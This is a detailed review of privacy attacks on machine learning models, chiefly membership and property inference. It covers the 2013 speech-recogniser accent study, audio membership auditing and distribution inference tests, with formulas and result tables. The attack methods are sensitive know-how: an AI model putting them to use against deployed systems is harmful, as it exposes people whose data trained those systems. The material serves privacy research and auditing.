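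The result depends on each category representing a single person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes model inversion, which concerns a category as a whole, from property inference, which looks for facts about only some of the training inputs. Inverting the bank's classifier would produce an applicant whom the model rates as very likely to repay, but who might not resemble any real customer.

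### Testing for membership through a copy

Membership tests have also worked on copies of larger models, though some of the results are weaker than they look. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) copied several classifiers from labels alone and ran a standard membership test on both the targets and the copies. The last two columns give the share of records the test correctly classified as members or non-members.

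| Target | Queries | Test on the target | Test on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 1,863 | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 6,317 | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8,429 | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| BBC news topics | 1,070 | 98.6% | 94.4% |

The non-members came from different collections. For CIFAR-10, the test had to separate training photographs from pictures of handwritten letters, which is possible without knowing anything about the training set. The CIFAR-10 copy labelled only 56% of images correctly, so its 90.4% result on this test is probably due more to the test being easy than to what the copy reveals.

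Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case with language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split one collection of instructions and answers in two, then trained the targets on one half and used the other half to train surrogates. Members and non-members came from the same collection. They scored each membership test by the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best tests scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the targets and 0.64 to 0.83 on surrogates, depending on the distillation method.

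The surrogates therefore revealed something about records they had never seen, but the tests could rarely identify a particular record with confidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the tests caught only about 7% of members on average, even with the largest GPT-2 surrogates. Most of the methods also used the target's full probabilities, which commercial services don't return.

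A surrogate seldom reproduces whole passages that the original model memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts, then trained surrogates with 1.4 billion parameters to copy it. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The large model had memorised 1,955 texts that a small model trained directly on the same data had not. A surrogate trained on the large model's full probabilities memorised 18 of them, and one trained only on its written answers memorised 50.

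The higher figure applies to someone copying a commercial model, but it probably overstates her chances, because the researchers prompted the large model with the openings of its own training texts, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. If the target outputs a private passage, the copier can read it in her query record without training a surrogate.

### Combining attacks

*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) examined whether one attack can strengthen another. The researchers used membership inference, property inference, attribute inference (here, predicting a hidden trait of an input from the target's internal calculations) and adversarial examples (inputs altered just enough to change the target's label). The size of the alteration helps an attacker because it tends to differ between members and non-members, and between models trained on different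 mixes of data.

They tested four combinations. The table gives the accuracy of the main attack on one type of network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Main attack | Supporting attack | Main attack alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89% | 96% |
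| Membership inference | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The largest gain is misleading because attribute inference alone did no better than guessing. The attacker had trained it on badly balanced data, and she used property inference to work out how to correct the balance. On another network, where attribute inference alone already worked, adding property inference raised accuracy only from 91.1% to 92.9%.

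The gains in property inference ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points across three networks and three image collections. For the first network, the gain on CIFAR-10 matched the gain from adding at least 300 shadow models. On celebrity faces, the combined attack was still right about only 60 to 63% of models. Two chains of three attacks did about as well as the corresponding pairs.

None of the combinations involved copying the target. The researchers left out model stealing because it turns a black-box model into a white-box one, which didn't fit their definition of a combination. They agree that it can strengthen many attacks. The gains from the combinations they tested are therefore no evidence that copying a model helps to infer the make-up of its training data.

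The meta-classifier learns from shadow models trained on real labels, so it is mismatched to a surrogate trained on another model's answers. An attacker could copy every shadow model in the same way as the target and train the meta-classifier on the copies, as Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues did for membership inference. That would require making hundreds of extra models, and the copies might still have lost the trace the attacker was looking for.

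### Auditing with a surrogate

Auditors use surrogates to find out how a model treats people, and may also hope to learn what is wrong with its training data. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed a method for auditors who can't query the target. The method requires only records that the target has already scored, along with what later happened to each person.

The auditor trains two models on these records. The mimic model is a surrogate that predicts the target's score, and the outcome model predicts what really happened. Both are transparent because each adds up separate contributions from every feature and from some pairs of features. The auditor can therefore plot the contribution of a feature such as age in both models and compare the curves. If the mimic's curve is higher at some age, the target apparently rates people of that age as riskier than the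 outcomes justify.

The researchers first tried this on scores whose workings they partly knew. One formula, which estimates the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic recovered those values exactly and gave the other features zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to eight others, including race and sex.

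They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending, with fewer than 7,000 records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county. The mimic rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes suggested. It also rated women as too risky and 18- and 19-year-olds as too safe.

The mimic copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 scored records reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The researchers suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the data. They tested this by checking whether the two models tended to go wrong on the same people, as they should if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome. The models' errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS, and almost uncorrelated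 for the other three scores. The differences between the curves could therefore partly reflect missing features.

Even an accurate copy of a model wouldn't show what caused a difference. Only 19% of the people in the COMPAS records used for the audit were women. The developer's training data may also have included too few women to estimate their risk well, but these records can't confirm that because they are probably not the training data. Tan and colleagues list other possible causes, such as a formula too simple to capture how features interact, or one kept simple on purpose.

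Their audit of the online lender Lending Club came closest to a finding about training data. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later ones. This difference was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the loan outcomes. The lender may have been slow to update its model with recent loans, or it may have chosen a cautious formula.

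An audit of this kind can therefore show that a model treats a group differently, and sometimes which features it uses, but it can't attribute the difference to the training data. A pattern in the copy may reflect the population the data came from. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, note that inferring a population's statistics is hard to distinguish from machine learning's normal purpose of capturing them. To estimate the proportion of women in the training set, an auditor would need to compare the target with models trained on known proportions. To find out whether a shortage of women caused the high scores, she would need the developer to retrain the model with more women in the data.

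## The speech recognition study: detecting speakers' accents in a trained model

In 2013, Ateniese and colleagues introduced the method of comparing a target model with models whose training data is known. They used it to detect whether a speech recogniser had been trained on speech from speakers of Indian English. They had white-box access and inferred this from the recogniser's parameters, without using its transcripts. A journal version appeared in September 2015.

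### What a speech recogniser stores

Most speech recognisers of the time used hidden Markov models, which treat a series of observations as the product of a series of unseen states. Ateniese and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Jason Eisner. In the year 2799, a climate scientist wants to know how hot each day was in Baltimore in the summer of 2007, but has only Eisner's diary of how many ice creams he ate. The ice creams are the observations, and the temperatures are the hidden states.

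In speech recognition, the observations are sounds. The hidden states are parts of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, such as the "t" and the "ee" in "tea". The recogniser cuts a recording into frames of about 10 milliseconds and describes each one by a list of numbers, 25 in this study, that summarise its mix of low and high frequencies. It stores two kinds of parameters for each state:

- Transition probabilities give the chance of staying in the state for another frame or moving on to the next. If the chance of staying is 0.8, the state lasts five frames on average but can last much longer, so the same model fits slow and fast speakers.
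- Means and variances give the typical value of each of the 25 numbers in that state and how widely it varies.

Suppose one state has a mean of 4 for the first number, another has a mean of 7, and both have a variance of 1. A frame whose first number is 5 is about four and a half times as likely under the first state as under the second. The recogniser makes this comparison for all 25 numbers in every frame and combines the results with the transition probabilities to find the most likely series of phonemes. A separate language model, which stores how likely words are to follow one another, helps it choose between words that sound alike.

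Training sets the means and variances. HTK, the toolkit that Ateniese and colleagues used, starts from averages over all the recordings and then refines the values for each phoneme. If most speakers pronounce a vowel unusually, the means for that vowel shift accordingly. The recogniser receives no accent labels, but the researchers expected its parameters to contain traces of the accents.

### Turning models into training examples

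The same paper uses a tiny neural network to show how a model's internal values can reveal facts about its training data. The network has eight inputs, only one of which is on at a time, and has to reproduce them after passing the information through three units. After training, the three units' values are close to a different binary number for each input. For the first input they are 0.89, 0.04 and 0.08, or roughly 100, and for the second they are 0.15, 0.99 and 0.99, or roughly 011. Someone who inspects these values can see that the network learned eight different inputs.

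The parameters of a speech recogniser are much harder to interpret, so Ateniese and colleagues trained a meta-classifier to interpret them. They followed the same steps as in the bank customer example, but split each shadow model into parts, one for each phoneme. Each part became a separate training example for the meta-classifier, with a list of numbers and a label for whether the shadow model's training set had the property of interest.

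To examine a target, the investigator splits it up the same way and gets one answer per part. The algorithm doesn't specify how to combine those answers into one for the whole model.

### The accent experiment

The researchers took 11,137 English recordings from VoxForge, a public collection that gives each speaker's gender, age range and dialect. They trained some recognisers only on speakers of Indian English and others only on people with other accents. They turned each phoneme in each recogniser into one row of data containing the phoneme's name, its 25 means, its 25 variances and the label "Indian" or "not Indian". They left out the transition probabilities.

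The meta-classifier was a decision tree, which they trained on 5,420 rows, half of them from recognisers trained on Indian speakers. They then tested it on 1,016 other rows:

| Speakers behind the row | Answer "Indian" | Answer "not Indian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 220 | 22 | 242 |
| Other accents | 72 | 702 | 774 |

The tree classified 922 test rows correctly, or 90.7%. Always answering "not Indian" would have been correct for 76.2% of the rows. A quarter of the tree's "Indian" answers were wrong.

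The tree was also very complicated, with 610 leaves, or one for every nine training rows. This suggests that it fit many exceptions rather than a simple pattern. One of the most useful features was the second of the 25 variances, whose typical value differed clearly between the two groups.

### Keeping the five most telling phonemes

Some phonemes sound much the same in every accent, and their rows only add noise. To find the phonemes that differ most, Ateniese and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves with means m1 and m2 and variances v1 and v2, it is

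D = (m1 − m2)² / (2·v2) + ½·(v1/v2 − 1 − ln(v1/v2))

If both variances are 1, means of 4 and 5 give a divergence of 0.5, while means of 4 and 4.1 give only 0.005. (The formula in the paper has v1 instead of v2 in the first term, which makes little difference when the variances are similar.)

The researchers trained one reference recogniser on Indian speakers alone and 100 recognisers on sets without Indian speakers. For each phoneme, they averaged the divergence over the 25 pairs of curves, then summed these averages over all 100 comparisons. They kept the five phonemes with the highest totals and trained a new tree on only the rows for those phonemes.

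The new tree classified 306 of 314 test rows correctly (97.5%) and had only 11 leaves. The researchers' precision and recall figures for each class don't match their table of results, but they would if the table's "Indian" and "not Indian" labels were swapped. Swapping the labels wouldn't change the overall accuracy.

The improvement from 90.7% to 97.5% is hard to interpret because the two tests must have used different rows. English has about 40 phonemes, so keeping five of them would have reduced the original 1,016 test rows to roughly 130, but the second test had 314. The share of Indian-accented rows also rose from about a quarter to about half.

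Ateniese and colleagues also don't say whether the test rows and training rows came from different recognisers or different speakers. If both used recordings of the same people, the tree could have learned to recognise those people's voices as well as their accent. Microphones and background noise also affect the means and variances, so differences in recording conditions could also explain the tree's results. The researchers used recordings made with similar equipment and processed them to reduce noise, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

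### Detecting Google traffic

A second experiment applied the same algorithm to a classifier of internet traffic. The classifier separates web browsing from DNS lookups, which translate website names into numerical addresses. Its inputs are summary statistics about each connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, and don't include the addresses of the computers involved.

The researchers trained 70 such classifiers on real traffic from a national network. All the web traffic in the training data was to Google's search engine for 35 of them, and none of it was for the other 35. The classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two categories by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A support vector machine stores the training records closest to this boundary. These records are called support vectors, and each one became a row for the meta-classifier.

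The meta-classifier correctly classified 5,098 of 5,291 support vectors, or 96.4%. The researchers' figures for each class again don't match their table, but they give a similar overall accuracy of about 95%.

This result is weaker than it appears because support vectors are training records. A web record stored by one of the first 35 classifiers is an actual connection to Google, so part of the meta-classifier's task was to distinguish Google connections from other web connections. That is much easier than finding an accent in a phoneme's averages. The result resembles Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a digit classifier that contained some of its training images.

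The test also pooled support vectors from all 70 classifiers. Ateniese and colleagues used cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests the meta-classifier on each part after training it on the rest. They describe splitting the pooled vectors, not the classifiers, so vectors from the same classifier probably ended up in both the training and test data. A stricter test would have set aside whole classifiers. They also reported that, in a variant with a different kind of classifier, noise added to protect individual records did not hide the Google traffic.

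### What the accent study did not test

HTK saves a recogniser as a text file that lists its parameters, and Ateniese and colleagues worked from those files. They also assumed that an attacker knows the target's algorithm. This white-box access was a reasonable assumption in 2013 for dictation software that people installed on their own computers. It doesn't hold for an online service that receives audio and sends back text, and the study doesn't show that the attack would work there.

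The researchers built every recogniser in the experiment themselves. They did not test a commercial product because they didn't have legal permission. They argued that their recognisers used the same kind of algorithm as a leading product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, and that attacking a product would only require preparing training sets for more complex properties. But a vendor would have trained its recogniser on different recordings, probably with settings that an attacker would have to guess. These differences could change the means and variances more than an accent does.

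The property was also extreme, since either all the speakers had an Indian accent or none did. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that such strongly biased training sets would probably produce poor classifiers that nobody would sell. It would be more realistic, but much harder, to tell whether 30% or 40% of the speakers were Indian. Suppose a phoneme's mean is 4 with no Indian speakers and 5 with only Indian speakers. The mean would then be about 4.3 with 30% Indian speakers and 4.4 with 40%. This difference is a tenth of the one the decision tree had to detect, and chance differences between speakers could easily hide it. The study's introduction also mentions inferring that most of the voices were female, but none of the experiments tested this.

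Finally, the accuracy figures are for individual phonemes, not whole recognisers. With about 40 phonemes each, the 1,016 rows in the first test would amount to about 25 recognisers, perhaps six of them trained on Indian speakers. The attack could be more accurate on whole recognisers than these figures suggest. An investigator could classify a recogniser by the majority result from its five most informative phonemes. If each were wrong 2.5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about once in 6,000 cases. But the five phonemes come from the same recordings, so an unusual group of speakers could make all five results wrong at once. The researchers don't report a result for whole recognisers.

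The method also depends on parameters having the same meaning in every model. For example, the third mean for "t" describes the same aspect of the same sound in any recogniser built this way. In a neural network, different units may perform the same function in different copies, so comparing the parameters position by position can fail. Most recognisers are now deep networks, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* cites an argument by later researchers that this way of training a meta-classifier works poorly on such networks because they are complex and have many parameters.

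### How later papers describe the study

Short descriptions of the study usually mention that the attack was white-box but leave out its other limits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, correctly describes it as the first property inference attack and as white-box, but doesn't mention that the property was all or nothing or that the test counted phonemes. *Lessons Learned* (2022), on defending against property inference, omits the same two points. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the study's attack, which uses model parameters, with its own, which uses only outputs.

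*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* describes a meta-classifier that judges whole classifiers. The attack was meant to do this, but the experiments did not measure it. The confusion starts in the original paper, where Ateniese and colleagues write that their meta-classifier correctly classified "classifiers", although the numbers they give refer to phonemes.

The term "property inference" can also mislead, because *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to mean guessing a private trait of a speaker, such as gender, from that person's speech. Such an attack can succeed without revealing anything about a recogniser's training data.

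### Was a particular person in the training data?

Later researchers attacked speech recognisers through their outputs, but to infer membership. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) wanted to let people check whether a company had trained a recogniser on their voice without consent. The person plays some recordings to the recogniser. The auditor has those recordings and knows what the person said in them, but gets only transcripts from the recogniser.

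The method relies on the fact that recognisers usually make fewer mistakes with voices they were trained on. For each recording, the auditor notes five things:

- how similar the transcript is in meaning to the correct text
- which characters are missing
- which characters are extra
- the length of the recording
- how fast the person speaks

If the recogniser transcribes "Kaffar's knife" as "calf our's knife", for example, the missing characters are K, F and A. The auditor computes the average, spread and other statistics of these measurements across all of the person's recordings. A meta-classifier then uses these statistics to predict whether the person was in the training set. Miao and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on transcripts from a shadow recogniser whose training speakers they knew.

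The auditor was right about 78.8% of people in a test where guessing would score 50%. It did less well when the shadow recogniser and the target had learned from different collections of speech:

| Target's training data | Auditor's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, like the shadow recogniser's | 78.8% |
| TIMIT, a collection of read sentences | 72.6% |
| TED talks | 66.9% |

Nine recordings per person were enough for 75% accuracy. The auditor's accuracy was highest, at up to 93.6%, when people submitted recordings that were in the training set. People may find this hard to do, because they seldom keep copies of what they say to a voice assistant.

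Miao and colleagues also tried the method on Apple's Siri and report an accuracy of 89.8%, but this is almost no evidence that the method works on Siri. Of the 58 test samples, 52 came from audiobook readers whose recordings they assumed Apple had not used, and the other six came from the owner of one iPhone. Answering "not in the training data" every time would have been 89.7% accurate. The six samples may also have been mislabeled, since the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't be certain Apple had trained Siri on the owner's recordings.

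### Was a particular recording in the training data?

In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues at Amazon studied single recordings, which may contain sensitive information even if the speaker's participation is known. They assumed that the attacker can't see the recogniser's parameters but receives several of its best guesses for each recording, with the probability it assigns to each. This is still black-box access, but it's more than most commercial services provide.

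The target model got 8.7% of words wrong on its training recordings and 14.8% on other recordings by the same speakers. The attack mostly exploited this difference. More than 60% of the recordings it flagged as members were members (precision), and it flagged more than 60% of all members (recall), even when the shadow recogniser had learned from TED talks and the target from audiobooks. The likelihoods hardly helped, which suggests that someone who sees only transcripts could do almost as well.

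Shah and colleagues emphasise that some speakers were much more exposed than others. The attack's precision was above 75% for about 39% of speakers and above 90% for about 26%. When they trained a recogniser so cautiously that the attack's overall accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing, precision was still above 75% for 25% of speakers.

Much of this may be luck, because the test included speakers with as few as one member and one non-member recording. For such a speaker, a coin toss for each recording would flag only the member one time in four, which counts as 100% precision. The test set held about 20 hours of speech from a collection with more than 2,000 speakers, so many speakers probably had only a few recordings in it. Precision per speaker would be more convincing if each speaker had dozens of recordings.

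Later membership studies test other kinds of access and other speech models. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (2024) argues that a company under investigation should give auditors more than transcripts, and tests methods that use the recogniser's raw scores or its parameters. *SLMIA-SR* (2023) examines systems that identify who is speaking. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) covers models that turn text into speech and finds that their outputs reveal which speakers and recordings were in the data used to adapt them. Tests for speakers generally worked better than tests for recordings, probably because a voice stays recognisable across sentences. Researchers have also begun testing language models that accept audio, as in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026).

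None of these tests measures the make-up of a training set. An auditor could in principle run a membership test on thousands of people and count how many of the apparent members have an Indian accent, but she would need recordings from a large share of the possible speakers, and the test's error rate could differ between accents. If a recogniser makes more mistakes with Indian speakers in general, a test that treats mistakes as a sign of non-membership will miss more of the Indian members.

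### Inferring a speaker's traits from weight changes

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the 2013 study, since it also looks for accents in a model's parameters, or weights. It examines federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model on their own data. Each device keeps its recordings and sends only the changed parameters to a central server. The researchers asked what someone who runs the server could learn from those changes.

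The attacker has the shared model before and after it was trained on one sentence from one speaker. She first trains a fresh copy of the shared model on each of a set of public recordings from people with known traits. She then summarises each group of weights in each copy by its mean, spread, minimum and maximum. For the small version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, this reduces 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. To tell men from women, for example, she averages these lists of numbers for each group and assigns a new speaker to the group whose average is closer.

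The researchers tested three widely used recognisers. Guessing would score 50% on each task.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |

The results for gender are surprising because gender is usually one of the easiest traits to hear. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the weights change most when a recogniser is trained further on speech unlike its earlier training data. All three recognisers had already learned from many men and women, so neither was unusual. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had learned mostly from native speakers reading audiobooks, so a foreign accent produced larger and more distinctive changes.

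The researchers tested this explanation on Wav2Vec2. At first, the attack could tell ten accents apart with at least 90% accuracy for each. They then trained the shared model on 137 recordings of people with those accents and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 20% or less for each of the ten. But the attack still worked well on five accents that the model had not yet been trained on, such as Japanese and Polish.

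The tests for gender, age and accent were easier than real use in one respect, because everyone read the same English sentence, so differences in the weights couldn't come from the words. People using a voice assistant say different things, which might hide the accent. The test groups were also small, with about 50 speakers for gender and for accent.

The study shows that a neural network's weights can reveal a speaker's accent, but only right after the network has trained on that one person's speech, and only if the attacker also has the version from before that training. An outsider examining a finished recogniser would have no earlier version to compare it with, and would be looking for the combined effect of thousands of speakers. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the 2013 method would work on modern recognisers.

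### The missing test on transcripts

The main studies on speech recognisers differ in both the access they assume and the question they answer:

| Study | What the investigator has | What she tries to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ateniese and colleagues | The recogniser's parameters | Whether all the training speakers had an Indian accent |
| Miao and colleagues | Transcripts, the recordings and their correct text | Whether a person was among the training speakers |
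| Shah and colleagues | Several guesses per recording with their likelihoods, and the correct text | Whether a recording was in the training set |
| Al-Ali and colleagues | The weights before and after training on one speaker | That speaker's gender, age group or accent |

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no experiment that infers the demographic make-up of a speech recogniser's training set from its transcripts alone. The closest work conjectures about the make-up from error rates. For example, Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* attributes the gap in error rates to training data dominated by white Americans' speech. Testing such an inference would require training many recognisers on known mixes of speakers, as Ateniese and colleagues did, and giving the meta-classifier only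 the recognisers' transcripts.

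## Estimating the make-up of training data from outputs alone

Researchers have inferred the make-up of training sets from the outputs of classifiers for census records, photographs and X-rays. Shadow models for these tasks take much less computation to train than shadow speech recognisers. The same experiments help to judge the common inference that a model's higher error rate for some group of people means its training data contained too few of them.

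### A guessing game with two training sets

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) defines a property as a yes-or-no question about a single record, such as whether the customer is a woman. The investigator has to decide whether the share of training records for which the answer is yes is t0 or t1.

Suri and Evans turn this task into a more general game. The game starts from a public source of data D, such as all loan applicants, and two rules, G0 and G1, for changing its make-up. G0 might make half of the applicants women, and G1 a fifth.

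1. The trainer tosses a coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1.
2. He draws a training set from D as changed by rule Gb and trains a model on it.
3. The investigator, who knows D and both rules but not b, gets white-box or black-box access to the model.
4. She guesses b.

Her success is measured by her advantage:

advantage = |P(she guesses 1 when b is 1) − P(she guesses 1 when b is 0)|

If the attacker guesses 1 in 85% of the games where b is 1 and in 25% of those where b is 0, her advantage is the difference, 0.6, and she is right 80% of the time. Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer gives an advantage of zero.

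The rules can change any feature of the data, including ones that aren't shares, such as the average number of links per page in a network. The game concerns the population that the trainer drew from, while membership inference concerns the particular records he drew. The game is easier than a real investigation because the investigator knows that one of two candidates is correct, whereas an auditor who suspects the bank of having too few women in its data has no such list.

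These experiments can go wrong if the two sets of models differ in some way besides the property. Suri and Evans repeated a white-box attack by Karan Ganju and colleagues that had distinguished models trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women, with 97% accuracy. Originally, the trainer and the attacker used some of the same records, and changing the share of women could also change the size of the training set and its mix of labels. When Suri and Evans separated the records and kept size and labels constant, accuracy fell to 62%. Most of the original success therefore came from something other than the share of women. The 2013 accent study may have had a similar problem, since it doesn't rule out that the same speakers appeared in both the trainer's and the attacker's data.

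### Three tests that need only outputs

Models usually do better on data that resembles their training data. The Loss Test, by Suri and Evans, uses this directly. The investigator collects two sets of test records with known labels, S0 and S1, one for each candidate make-up, and measures the accuracy of the target M on both:

guess 1 if acc(M, S1) > acc(M, S0), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the bank's classifier correctly classifies 88% of the applicants in S0, half of whom are women, and 90% of those in S1, a fifth of whom are women. Under the Loss Test, the higher accuracy on S1 is taken to mean that a fifth of the training records were women's. But men's repayments may be easier to predict, in which case every classifier would do better on S1, whatever its training data. In Suri and Evans's census experiments on the share of women, the test did barely better than guessing.

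Their Threshold Test corrects for this with shadow models, 50 for each make-up. The investigator measures every shadow model's accuracy on both test sets, then calculates for each test set Sc how far apart the two groups of models are:

γc = sum of acc(M0, Sc) over all shadow models M0 − sum of acc(M1, Sc) over all shadow models M1

Here M0 stands for models trained on the first make-up and M1 for models trained on the second. She keeps the test set with the larger absolute gap and finds the accuracy threshold that best separates the two groups. Suppose that on S1 the shadow models score about 89% if their training data was half women and about 92% if it was one-fifth women, so a threshold of 90.5% separates them. The bank's classifier scored 90%, so she now infers that its training data was half women, the opposite of the Loss Test's result.

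Accuracy reduces thousands of answers to a single number. The KL Divergence Attack, which Suri, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022), compares confidence values input by input. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that Ateniese and colleagues used to choose their phonemes. For a shadow model N and the target M, the divergence is

D(N, M) = average over inputs x of [N1(x)·ln(N1(x)/M1(x)) + … + Nc(x)·ln(Nc(x)/Mc(x))]

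where N1(x) to Nc(x) are the shadow model's confidence values for the c labels and M1(x) to Mc(x) are the target's. The investigator then takes pairs of shadow models, one from each make-up, and calculates

vote = D(M0, M) − D(M1, M)

A positive vote means that the target's answers are closer to those of the second model. She adds up the votes and guesses 1 if the total is positive. (In their experiments, Suri and colleagues used a random 80% of the pairs, rescaled the differences and combined them by voting.)

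Suppose that, for one applicant, the target gives "repaid" a confidence of 0.80. A shadow model whose training data were half women gives 0.70, and one whose training data were a fifth women gives 0.82. The divergences are 0.028 and 0.001, so this applicant's result favours a fifth over half as the estimate for the target's training data. One result isn't proof, but small differences like these can add up over many inputs and pairs of models.

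### How many records a guess is worth

The accuracy of a guess between two possible make-ups is hard to interpret without knowing how much they differ. A single record is enough to distinguish a training set of all women from one with no women, but distinguishing 50% women from 51% takes many records. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into n_leaked, the number of training records the investigator would have to see to guess as accurately.

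They start from a limit on what anyone could achieve with n records. Divide the smaller share of women by the larger, do the same for the shares of men, and call the larger result r. Then

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½·√(1 − rⁿ)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the attack's accuracy ω and solving for n gives

n_leaked = ln(4ω(1 − ω)) / ln r

On census records, the KL Divergence Attack distinguished models trained on 50% women from models trained on 20% women with 89.8% accuracy. The ratio of the two proportions is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for women and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for men, and r is the larger of these, 0.625. Since 4 × 0.898 × 0.102 is 0.366, n_leaked is ln(0.366)/ln(0.625), or about 2.1 records.

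This figure is a minimum, and the real number is much higher. Someone who sees two records and answers "20%" when neither is a woman's is right only 69.5% of the time. Even with the best possible rule, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, she would need 16 records to reach 89.8%. The gap between the minimum and the real number grows as the make-ups get closer. The formula gives 84 records for distinguishing 50% from 51% with 95% accuracy, but about 27,000 are needed. So n_leaked ranks attacks on the same pair of make-ups correctly but is unreliable for comparing attacks on different pairs. It also makes the attacks look weaker than they are. Suri and colleagues write that the best earlier attacks mostly leaked no more than one or two records would reveal, which is true only of this minimum.

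For an investigator who estimates the share directly, Suri and Evans use a different formula:

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / squared error

where α is the true share. This is the number of records whose average would have the same expected squared error. They tested direct estimates with white-box meta-classifiers. For the share of women in a set of hand X-rays, the mean squared error was 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points. For the share of women in census data, the typical error was about 23 points. For the share of white people it was 30 points, hardly better than the 32 points from answering "50%" every time, and yet the formula credits this attack with 6 records. An attack that leans towards 50% gets a very good score whenever the true share happens to be near 50%. Suri and colleagues left direct estimates from outputs to future work.

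### Results for outputs and for parameters

Suri and colleagues compared their attack with the Threshold Test, with a meta-classifier that works from outputs, and with the white-box method of Ganju and colleagues. Equivalent units can be in different positions in different neural networks. The white-box method handles this by passing each unit's weights through the same function and adding up the results, so the order of the units doesn't matter.

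The table gives the percentage of correct guesses when the share was either 50% or 20%. In the last row, the choice was between averages of 13 and 10 links per paper.

| What the target predicts | Property of the training set | Threshold Test | Meta-classifier on outputs | KL Divergence Attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census records | Women | 50.0 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 78.6 |
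| Income, from census records | White people | 53.2 | 52.6 | 92.4 | 74.2 |
| Surgical procedure, from Texas hospital records | Women | 50.0 | 50.0 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Surgical procedure | White people | 50.9 | 50.0 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| Surgical procedure | Hispanic people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 78.4 | 50.0 |
| Open mouth, from celebrity photographs | Wavy hair | 52.0 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 92.0 |
| Smile | Women | 54.4 | 57.6 | 89.6 | 57.6 |
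| Gender | Young people | 50.3 | 52.6 | 86.4 | 81.0 |
| Open mouth | High cheekbones | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 95.8 |
| Age group, from hand X-rays | Women | 90.0 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Sex, from hand X-rays | Younger patients | 95.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 66.0 |
| Subject of a paper, from citations | Links per paper | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 87.4 |

The new black-box attack beat the white-box one in ten of the twelve cases. Suri and colleagues think the white-box meta-classifier does worse because it has to find the few relevant patterns among a huge number of parameters. The outputs don't contain more information than the parameters, since anyone who has the parameters can calculate the outputs and run the black-box attack too.

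The white-box attack did better than the black-box attack on wavy hair and high cheekbones. Wavy hair is almost uncorrelated with having an open mouth, so it is of little use to a classifier of open mouths, and little could be inferred from the classifier's outputs about how common it was. The white-box attack still inferred this from the parameters with 92% accuracy. A property that can be inferred from parameters therefore can't always be inferred from outputs, even though the best known output attack is usually stronger. But a higher correlation with the task doesn't always make a property easier to infer. Of the four properties tested on celebrity photographs, high cheekbones had the highest correlation, at 0.42, but the black-box attack did better on women and young people, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.28.

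The paper describes the Texas hospital records as carrying virtually no risk. That matches the results of the three older attacks but not the new one, which reached 78 to 89%. It is therefore risky to judge a data set safe because known attacks fail on it. The census classifiers also looked fairly safe from black-box attacks before 2022.

### When the investigator knows less about the target

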